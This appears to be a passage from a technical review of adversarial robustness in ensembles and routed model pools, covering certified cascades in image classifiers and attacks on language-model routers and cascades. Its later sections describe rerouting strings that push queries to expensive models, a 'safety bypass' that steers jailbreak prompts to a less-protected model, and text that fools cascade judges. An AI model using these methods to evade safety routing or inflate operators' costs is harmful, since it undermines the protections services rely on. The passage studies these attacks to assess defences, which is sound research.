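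where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. The shares come from sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

### Certified members don't make a certified cascade

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied ensembles that run their members in a fixed order and return the first answer that has a robustness certificate. If no answer has one, the ensemble returns the last member's answer without a certificate. Earlier work had treated the whole cascade as certified whenever the answering member was.

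That is a mistake, because a member's certificate covers its own label but not the choice of member. Take two members and two images, $x$ and $x'$, that are within $\epsilon$ of each other:

| Image | Member 1 | Member 2 | Cascade's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | dog, no certificate | cat, certified | cat |
| $x'$ | dog, certified | cat, no certificate | dog |

Both members' certificates are correct because neither member changes its label. But the cascade's answer changes from "cat" to "dog", so the cascade's certificate at $x$ is false. This can also happen under the most-confident rule if member 2 is more confident at $x$ and member 1 is more confident at $x'$.

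Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack. It looks for a nearby image on which the earlier members lose their certificates and a member with a different label gains one. It also tries to pass the image to the last member, which needs no certificate to answer. They tested it on cascades that Eric Wong and co-workers had released in 2018. These are four of the results for $L_\infty$ attacks:

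| Dataset and bound | Best member's certified accuracy | Cascade's claimed certified accuracy | Share of those certificates broken | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |

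On MNIST, the cascade is far worse than its best member alone, probably because Wong and co-workers trained each later member only on images that the earlier ones couldn't certify. The later members do poorly on all other images, and the attack routes such images to them.

The damage on CIFAR-10 is much smaller. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below its best member's certified accuracy, but this is true in only 7 of their 15 settings, all 7 of them on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the cascade might still be more robust than its best member, though nobody can prove it with the cascade's own certificates.

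They also propose a sound alternative, a weighted vote. Write $V_1(k)$ for the total weight of certified members that choose label $k$, and $V_0$ for the weight of all the uncertified members. The vote for $y$ has a certificate if

$$V_1(y) > V_0 + V_1(k) \quad \text{for every } k \neq y .$$

Within the radius, the certified members can't change their labels. In the worst case, every uncertified member switches to the same rival $k$, and $y$ still wins.

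In principle, a vote can have higher certified accuracy than any of its members. Suppose three members are each certified on 50 of 100 images, and 75 of the images are each covered by two members. The vote then has a certified accuracy of 75%. In the experiments, no vote beat the best member. Wong's members succeeded on so few of the same images that an equal vote had a certified accuracy of only 0.01% in one MNIST test. Members trained independently succeeded on too many of the same images for voting to help, and scored 95.56% together, against 95.61% for the best one alone.

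### When can the most-confident rule have a certificate?

Suppose a certifier can bound each member's confidence over the whole neighbourhood of $x$. Call the lowest possible confidence of member $i$ there $l_i$ and the highest $u_i$. If $u_i < l_j$ for some other member $j$, then $j$ is more confident than $i$ everywhere in the neighbourhood, and the scheduler never selects $i$. The members it could select are therefore among

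$$C(x) = \{\, i : u_i \ge \max_j l_j \,\}.$$

This gives two sufficient conditions for certifying the pool's label at $x$:

- The route is constant, meaning that $C(x)$ contains one member, and that member has a certificate at $x$.
- Several members could be selected, but every member in $C(x)$ has a certificate at $x$ for the same label.

In both cases, whichever member answers at $x'$ must give the same label as at $x$. Even if the route stays constant, the member still needs a certificate, because an attack could fool it while the scheduler keeps sending it the image.

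Here are some invented bounds for one image:

| Member | Confidence over the neighbourhood | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Defended A | 0.62 to 0.80 | cat |
| Defended B | 0.55 to 0.75 | cat |
| Defended C | 0.30 to 0.50 | none |
| Undefended D | 0.40 to 0.9999 | none |

Without D, the pool has a certificate because C can never win, and A and B would both answer "cat", whichever the scheduler picks. Adding D removes the certificate because A would need a confidence above 0.9999 on every nearby image to rule D out, and most defended models aren't that confident even on clean images.

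A single undefended member can therefore remove nearly all of a pool's certificates, however many defended members the pool has. The conditions are sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. The weakness is usually real, though, because attacks routinely make undefended networks confidently wrong. The undefended member would be harmless if it were very confident only when right.

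### Certified selection between a robust and an accurate model

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a mixed pool with robustness certificates. The system, ACES, has a smoothed robust model, an accurate undefended model and a smoothed selector. The selector picks the robust model when that model's entropy is low. It doesn't use the undefended model's confidence, so an attacker gains nothing by raising that confidence.

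The selector needs its own certificate, and there are three possible results:

1. If the selector certifiably picks the robust model, ACES returns that model's label. The certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the model's.
2. If it certifiably picks the undefended model, ACES returns that label with no certificate.
3. If it can't certify either choice, ACES returns the label that both models agree on, or abstains if they disagree.

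On ImageNet, changing the entropy threshold gave these results:

| Clean images certifiably sent to the robust model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at $L_2$ radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 45.0% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 78.0% | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 42.2% |

The second row is a good compromise for many uses. If every attacked image without a certificate counts as an error, this setting is more accurate overall than either model alone when attacks make up between about 11% and 62% of queries. However, the robust model supplies all the certificates, and the undefended model only improves clean accuracy, on images that the system leaves unprotected.

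Requiring a constant route can be too strict when there are many possible routes. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to certify mixture-of-experts language models, in which routers inside the network send each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They could certify no inputs when they required the same experts throughout the neighbourhood, so they required only that the route stay within a larger set of experts, and then certified the label of a network restricted to that set. This resembles the condition that every member in $C(x)$ must support the same label.

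On a set of film reviews, attacks broke 33% of the certificates from a smoothing method that ignored routing. With 12 experts out of 60, Wang and colleagues certified 64% of inputs instead of 94%, and attacks broke 6% of the certificates. They blame the earlier failures on changing routes, which is doubtful because the mathematics of smoothing works for any classifier, whatever happens inside it. A more likely cause is that both methods use samples to estimate a constant, but the proof needs its worst-case value.

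When the set grew to 24 experts, attacks broke 45% of the new certificates, although the stated chance of failure was 10% and the theorem should hold for a set of any size. The proof also bounds only which experts the model uses most across a whole text, so individual words can still go to experts outside the set. *CertMoE* shows how strict an exact-route condition is, but its certificates aren't proofs in the usual sense.

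### Unanimity, majority and averaging

Pools that combine answers can be easier to certify than pools that select one. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) compares three ways of combining answers. A unanimity pool returns a label if all its members agree, and otherwise rejects the input. A majority pool returns a label if more than half its members choose it, and otherwise rejects the input. An averaging pool adds up the members' outputs and returns the highest-scoring class.

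They count a rejection as a success under attack, so robustness for the unanimity and majority pools means only that no nearby image gets a wrong answer. An attacker might still force the pool to reject everything. The table compares how many members need a certificate for the correct label:

| Rule | Certified members that are enough | What the attacker can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | One | Get a wrong answer |
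| Majority | More than half | Change the answer |
| Averaging | None individually, but the combined network needs a certificate | Change the answer |
| Most confident | Every member that could be selected | Change the answer |

Suppose a pool like Morphence's on CIFAR-10 has one undefended member and nine defended members, all certified to label an image "cat", which is the correct label. If the pool answers only when its members are unanimous, it can't return a wrong label, and if it takes a majority vote, it must return "cat". Routing to the most confident member has no such guarantee, because the undefended member might be the most confident and return another label.

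Certifying that the average is correct also guarantees that the members won't all output the same wrong class. If every member scored the same wrong class above the true one, so would their average. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose two members give "cat" and "dog" the logits (2, 1) and (0, 5) for an image of a cat. Their top classes differ, so the unanimity pool safely rejects the image, but their average is (1, 3), so the averaging pool outputs "dog".

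Jonas and Evans tested these rules on MNIST at a bound of 0.1, with small networks trained to be robust on different digits. A single network trained for all digits had certified accuracy of 72.7%. The best averaging pool of two reached 78.1%, and a pool of ten reached 85.6%. Requiring unanimity among the ten gave 85.4% and cut the clean error rate to 0.1%, but the pool rejected 9.7% of clean images.

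Certifying a majority in pools of five models, one member at a time, worked for almost no images. Each member was trained to be robust on only two of the ten digits, so three members would rarely have certificates for the same image. The averaging method avoids this by certifying the combined network, but Jonas and Evans could run it only on tiny models.

### What would a reliable gate imply?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to classify the attacked image correctly. He considers a detector that either returns a label or rejects the input. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

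Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker may have moved by up to $\epsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives there.

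The search always finds an image, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so the detector's label for it must be right.

The search is far too slow to use in practice. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. A detection result that implies a record-breaking classifier is therefore suspicious. Of 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Certified results, which a weak attack can't inflate, matched his theorem closely. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

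The theorem also applies to a gate that protects undefended members. Treat the gate and the undefended group as one detector, and count an image that the gate flags as rejected. If the gate flags a share $F$ of clean images and misses a share $M$ of attacks, and the undefended group gets a share $E$ of clean images wrong, then the detector's robust accuracy is at least

$$1 - F - M - E .$$

The undefended model in the RobustBench pair has $E$ of about 5%. Tramèr's best CIFAR-10 classifier had 79% accuracy at 4/255. If a gate flags 5% of clean images, missing fewer than about 11% of the worst possible attacks at 8/255 would imply a better classifier than that. Classifiers have improved since then, so the 11% is only a rough guide. Still, if a gate misses only 2% of attacks in a test, the test probably didn't include the worst ones.

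Morphence-2.0's stricter gate caught every FGSM and PGD image on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.3, but it almost certainly wouldn't catch every possible attack of that size. The base model's clean error was about 16%. Even if the gate flagged a fifth of clean images, catching every attack would imply an even less plausible classifier, with at least 63% robust accuracy at 0.15, or about 38/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% at only 13/255.

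A good gate may still be possible. The theorem shows only that a good gate would imply a good, slow classifier, and such a classifier may exist. The theorem also concerns whether adversarial examples exist, not how hard they are to find, so a gate could still stop an attacker who can make only a few queries. And it requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of an adversarial patch's size doesn't.

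Even with a reliable gate, the defended members would still have to classify the flagged images correctly at the full distance $\epsilon$. The complete pool never rejects an input, so it is an ordinary classifier and gains no extra factor of two.

### Guarantees for a learned router

Another approach is to train the router against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that send each query either to a main model or to one of several experts, which can be other models or people. The main model and the experts are already trained. A separate network, called the rejector, scores each of them for the query, and the query goes to the one with the highest score.

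An attacker can target the rejector, which assigns each query to an expert, in two ways. An untargeted attack changes the input to raise the rejector's loss, so that the query goes to an unsuitable expert. A targeted attack sends the query to a chosen expert, perhaps because that expert is weak or because the attacker profits when that expert gets more work.

Their defence, SARD, trains the rejector with an extra penalty when its score differences change under small perturbations. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, one of them deliberately weak:

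| Rejector | Clean | Untargeted attack | Steered to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

SARD loses 5.8 points of accuracy on clean inputs but gains much more than that under attack. It also did well on other tasks: on an object-detection dataset, for example, an untargeted attack cut the standard system's score from 44.4 to 9.7, but SARD's only from 43.9 to 39.0.

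What Montreuil and colleagues prove is a statement about training, called consistency. The error they care about is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise a smoother substitute. Suppose the main model's error is within $\epsilon_0$ of the best possible, and the rejector's substitute loss is within $\epsilon_1$ of its own best. Under some technical assumptions, the system's error under attacks on the rejector is then within

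$$\epsilon_0 + c\,\epsilon_1$$

of the best possible, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the choice of loss. This is useful for choosing a loss, but it isn't a certificate. It doesn't guarantee the route for any particular query, and the best possible error might itself be high. The bound for the loss that SARD actually minimises is also looser, because it compares that loss with the minimum of a different, smaller one. The gap may therefore never reach zero, even with perfect training.

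The result is harder to apply to a mixed pool of defended and undefended models, because Montreuil and colleagues assume that the attack changes only the routing. They give the rejector the altered input but calculate the experts' errors on the clean one. In a pool like Morphence's, the selected member also receives the altered image. If the best member for the clean image is undefended, a rejector that resists the attack will keep sending the image there, and the attack only has to fool that member.

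## Does the same failure occur when queries are routed among language models?

The same failure partly occurs with language models. Many services keep a pool of models that usually differ in cost and answer quality, and sometimes in safety training. Attackers can manipulate which model receives a query, but they often want the better one, because it gives them better answers or costs the operator more.

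### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any of them has answered. In the usual case of one weak, cheap model $M_w$ and one strong, expensive model $M_s$, a small classifier gives the query a score $S(x)$ for how much it needs the strong one:

$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} M_w(x) & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \\ M_s(x) & \text{if } S(x) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

A cascade runs the weak model first. It returns the weak model's answer if that model's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the query to the strong model.

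A cascade resembles the most-confident rule more than a router does, because the weak model's confidence decides whether that model answers. But the cascade compares this confidence with a fixed threshold, not with the strong model's confidence, so if the weak model is confidently wrong, the strong model doesn't run. A router ignores the models' confidence, so an attacker gains nothing by raising it and has to fool the router instead. In this respect a router is more like the gate in Morphence-2.0 or the rejector in learning-to-defer.

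Confidence is also harder to define for a model that writes text. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests three measures: the probability of the token that states the answer, the average probability across the whole response, and the agreement between several sampled responses. Other cascades use a separate small model to judge each answer. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) found that using the models' internal signals instead of the largest probability could cut the number of queries passed to the large model by up to 42.5%. This lowers cost, but it doesn't show how reliable the signals would be under attack.

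### Pushing queries to the expensive model

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, consider an attacker who controls part of the prompt, as any chatbot user does. The attacker might want to run up the operator's bill, or to get strong-model answers from a service priced on the assumption that most queries will go to the weak model. The attacker puts a short nonsense string, found by automated search, in front of the query. One string works for many queries, so the attacker needs to run the search only once.

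They tested four open-source routers. One looks up similar past queries, one learns a score for each pairing of query and model (matrix factorisation), one is a small text classifier called BERT, and one is a language model that rates difficulty from 1 to 5. They set each threshold to send about half of normal queries to the strong model. The table gives the share of weak-model queries that the string moved to the strong model when the attacker knew the router:

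| Questions | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, open-ended | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Strings computed on one router were less effective against another, moving 16% to 82% of queries on MMLU, depending on the pair of routers. In tests of commercial routers in late 2024, the strings moved 79% to 91% of weak-model queries on Unify, which raised costs by a factor of about 1.7, but only 15% to 21% on NotDiamond in the main test. On OpenRouter, some strings sent every query to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, and others had no effect.

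The nonsense rarely made the answers worse. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the strong model is much better at mathematics. On MMLU, where the two models are about equally good, accuracy hardly changed. The strong model's own accuracy on GSM8K is given as 57%, so the gain there may be slightly inflated, possibly because the attack tests used only 100 of the questions.

An obvious defence is to filter queries by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is high for nonsense. Against the similarity router, a filter on GSM8K caught 97% of attacked queries and flagged only 3% of normal ones. Shafran and colleagues then changed their search to find strings with ordinary perplexity, and the same filter caught none of the attacked queries in their example. Across ten strings for each router, the filter's average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71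 on GSM8K and close to 0.5, which is chance level, on the other two question sets.

Evading the filter lowered the attack's success rate on MMLU from 100% to 66% against BERT, and from 90% to 59% against the similarity router. But the filter was only a modest obstacle once the attacker's search included it, as with the image detectors that He and colleagues attacked. An operator could also watch for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, but an attacker can open new accounts.

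### Strange text tends to look difficult

The typical routing mistake is the opposite of the one in image pools, because a query with nonsense attached tends to go to the strong model. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, even random strings, chosen without any search, sent the strong model between 6% and 97% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model.

Searching for strings that send queries to the weak model worked less reliably. When the router used matrix factorisation, the search moved 67% to 78% of strong-model queries to the weak model. Against the language-model router, it moved at most 5% of them to the weak model, and it moved 21% to 55% of weak-model queries to the strong one. So an attacker who ignores routing might well face the stronger model. I wouldn't rely on this for safety, though, because the matrix-factorisation router did so badly.

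### Reaching a less protected model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible harms into three kinds: higher cost, lower answer quality, and a "safety bypass", in which a harmful request goes to a model less likely to refuse it. The paper uses the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. The results below are for an attacker who could see the router's scores. The first two columns are for GSM8K, and the last two are for 250 harmful prompts, most of them already disguised with known jailbreak methods.

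| Router | Moved to strong | Moved to weak | Harmful prompts moved to weak | Harmful prompts that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% | 45.2%, 52.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 42.8%, 73.4% |
| Similarity | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 45.2%, 58.9% |
| Language model | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 40.4%, 39.5% |

The safety bypass is the closest of these to the failure in Morphence, because the attacker gains by reaching the less protected member. The same accounting works here too. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76.0%. Under attack, the matrix-factorisation router sent 96.2% of them to Mixtral, so we should expect

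$$0.962 \times 76.0 + 0.038 \times 10.4 \approx 73.5,$$

and the measured rate was 73.4%. Nearly all the extra harm therefore comes from the change of model.

However, most of the danger existed before anyone attacked the router. Success rates were 40% to 45%, about four times the rate for GPT-4o alone. These rates are partly a result of the test's design, which set each threshold at the median score of the harmful prompts and so sent half of them to Mixtral even without an attack. A real service would set the threshold using its ordinary traffic, so the share of harmful requests reaching the weak model could be higher or lower.

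### A detector for rerouting

RerouteGuard, the defence, is a detector that blocks suspicious queries before they reach the router. Its developers trained a small text model to recognise whether two queries are of the same kind, normal or attacked. The detector compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks it if the model classifies it as different from more than half of them.

In tests on four sets of questions, the detector caught nearly every attack and wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average. It did slightly worse, with 96% accuracy, on difficult but innocent queries, which most need the strong model. If 1% of queries are attacks and the detector catches them all while wrongly blocking 2.5% of normal queries, only about 29% of the blocked queries would be attacks. Each false alarm is also more serious than in Morphence-2.0, where a diverted query still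 gets an answer.

The simpler defences in the same tests did poorly. A perplexity filter missed every attack whose added text was readable. A majority vote among the four routers let 99% to 100% of attacks through, because a string that fools one router usually fools the others.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. An attacker who could see its scores never succeeded, and one with full access to its weights succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. An attacker who can keep trying new strings would probably still succeed eventually.

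Both of these adaptive attacks may have been weaker than they could be. The score-based attack evaluates the added string by itself, though the detector will see it joined to a query. The formula for the full-access attack seems to have the wrong sign. If its detector score means the same as in the other formula, minimising the loss would make the attack easier to detect. The code may use the opposite score, in which case the sign is right. The training and detection tests used ordinary questions, mostly to study attacks that raise costs, so they don't show whether the detector would stop a safety bypass.

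### Cascades that accept wrong answers

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades in which a small separate model judges the weak model's answer and decides whether to accept it. They added text to each query that aimed to do two things at once: make the weak model answer wrongly, and make the judge accept the wrong answer. For one cascade that classified news headlines, the results were:

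| | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Strong model alone | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Judge's decisions | 86.5% | 18.0% |
| Whole cascade | 78.0% | 21.0% |

The strong model still classified 63% of the attacked headlines correctly, but the cascade got only 21% right. The weak model was wrong on 84% of the headlines, and the judge made the right decision on only 18%. Even if all of those right decisions were to reject wrong answers, the judge must have accepted a wrong answer on at least 66% of all headlines.

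Sun and colleagues derive a formula for this loss. For two models, if the cascade accepts the weak model's answer on a share $s$ of queries, then

$$\Pr[\text{cascade wrong}] - \Pr[\text{strong model wrong}] = s\,(e_w - e_s),$$

where $e_w$ and $e_s$ are the two models' error rates on the accepted queries. The left side was −2 points before the attack, so the weak model did slightly better than the strong one on the queries it kept. Under attack it was 42 points. They argue that a cascade is inherently less accurate than its strongest member even without an attack, but this assumes that the strongest member is at least as good on every group of queries, and their own clean result is a counterexample.

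The exact figures for the judge may be unreliable, because in another cascade they conflict with the reported cost. The weak model there was right on 50% of the attacked queries and the judge was right on 19%, so the judge must have sent at least 31% of queries to the strong model unnecessarily. The reported cost suggests that the cascade sent only about 14%. The accuracy of the whole cascade doesn't depend on those figures. It fell from 85.0% to 52.5%, while the strong model alone kept 84.0%.

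Attack text computed on open models also worked against a cascade of commercial ones, lowering its accuracy from 93.5% to 76.0%, while the strong model alone scored 87.0%. Filters helped only partly. At its most aggressive setting, one filter stopped about 80% of attacks but interfered with 46% of normal queries.

An attacker can also lower a model's confidence. Liu and colleagues studied cascades of models that answer questions about images, and trained one patterned frame that can go around any image. The frame flattens the weak model's output probabilities, much as a high temperature would, but leaves the image readable enough for the strong model to answer. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, it cut one weak model's average answer probability from 0.87 to 0.04 and another's from 0.73 to 0.09. The other two measures of confidence fell less, going from 0.86 to 0.49 and from 0.55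 to 0.30 for the first model.

The attacker needed outputs from the weak model or a related one, but didn't need to know the cascade's threshold or which measure it used. In a cascade, this attack mainly costs money. Under the most-confident rule, the same ability would be more dangerous because an attacker could use it to keep the defended members from being selected.

### Choosing among detectors of malicious prompts

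Cascades also appear in defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model will read. A fast detector checks the text first, and a slower one checks it only if the fast one is unsure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Send a SCOUT First* that a fixed cascade keeps the fast detector's mistakes whenever that detector is confident.

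Their system, SCOUT, estimates which detectors to trust before running any of them:

1. It keeps a record of how every detector behaved on 400 example inputs, and finds the ten examples whose structure is most like the new input.
2. A small language model reads those records and predicts whether each detector will be right about the new input, and how long it will take.
3. SCOUT runs the cheap detectors that it expects to be right, and takes a weighted vote.
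4. If the vote is too close, it asks GPT-4o to judge, unless it expects GPT-4o to be wrong. If it expects every cheap detector to be wrong, it goes straight to GPT-4o.

This replaces a detector's confidence with evidence about its past accuracy on similar inputs, which is a better basis for routing. On a benchmark of 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs, the main setting compares with GPT-4o as follows:

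| | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs passed | Accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 656 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 395 s |

SCOUT missed about 16 attacks, compared with 30 for GPT-4o, but blocked about 14 harmless inputs, compared with 4. It therefore classified only about four more of the 450 inputs correctly, and that advantage depends on a benchmark in which more than half the inputs are attacks. SCOUT makes fewer total errors than GPT-4o only when attacks exceed about 48% of traffic. If a more realistic 1% of 10,000 inputs were attacks, SCOUT would detect about 94 of them and raise about 710 false alarms, while GPT-4o would detect about 88 and raise about 210. The extra false alarms might be worth it for an agent that can send money, but probably not for a tool that summarises web pages.

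The benchmark's attacks aim to hijack the model that reads the text, and the main results don't cover attacks that also target SCOUT's predictions. SCOUT uses the attacker's text both to choose its examples and to make those predictions. Text that resembles inputs on which a weak detector did well could therefore lead SCOUT to trust that detector wrongly.

### How much of the image result carries over?

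The headline cascade is good evidence that, as in Morphence, a weak model can decide the answer when a stronger one would have been right. But the attack on the cascade was computed to fool the judge, whereas ordinary PGD misrouted nearly every image in Morphence without targeting the scheduler. None of these language-model experiments shows that an ordinary attack on a weak model also makes it more confident in its wrong answer.

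The same failure may not occur among language models. On an image classifier, PGD directly raises the confidence that the scheduler compares. An attack on a language model may aim for a long harmful response, and a cascade may measure confidence by the agreement between samples or by a separate judge. The attack is therefore less closely tied to the routing signal, except perhaps in multiple-choice tasks, where the probability of the answer token works much like a classifier's confidence.

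These experiments also don't include a pool in which several language models answer every query and the most confident answer is selected. A direct test would compute an attack on the weak model alone, without using the routing signal, and count how many of the resulting wrong answers have confidence above the cascade's threshold. Putting the same answers in a pool with the stronger model's would show how often a wrong answer is selected over a correct one.
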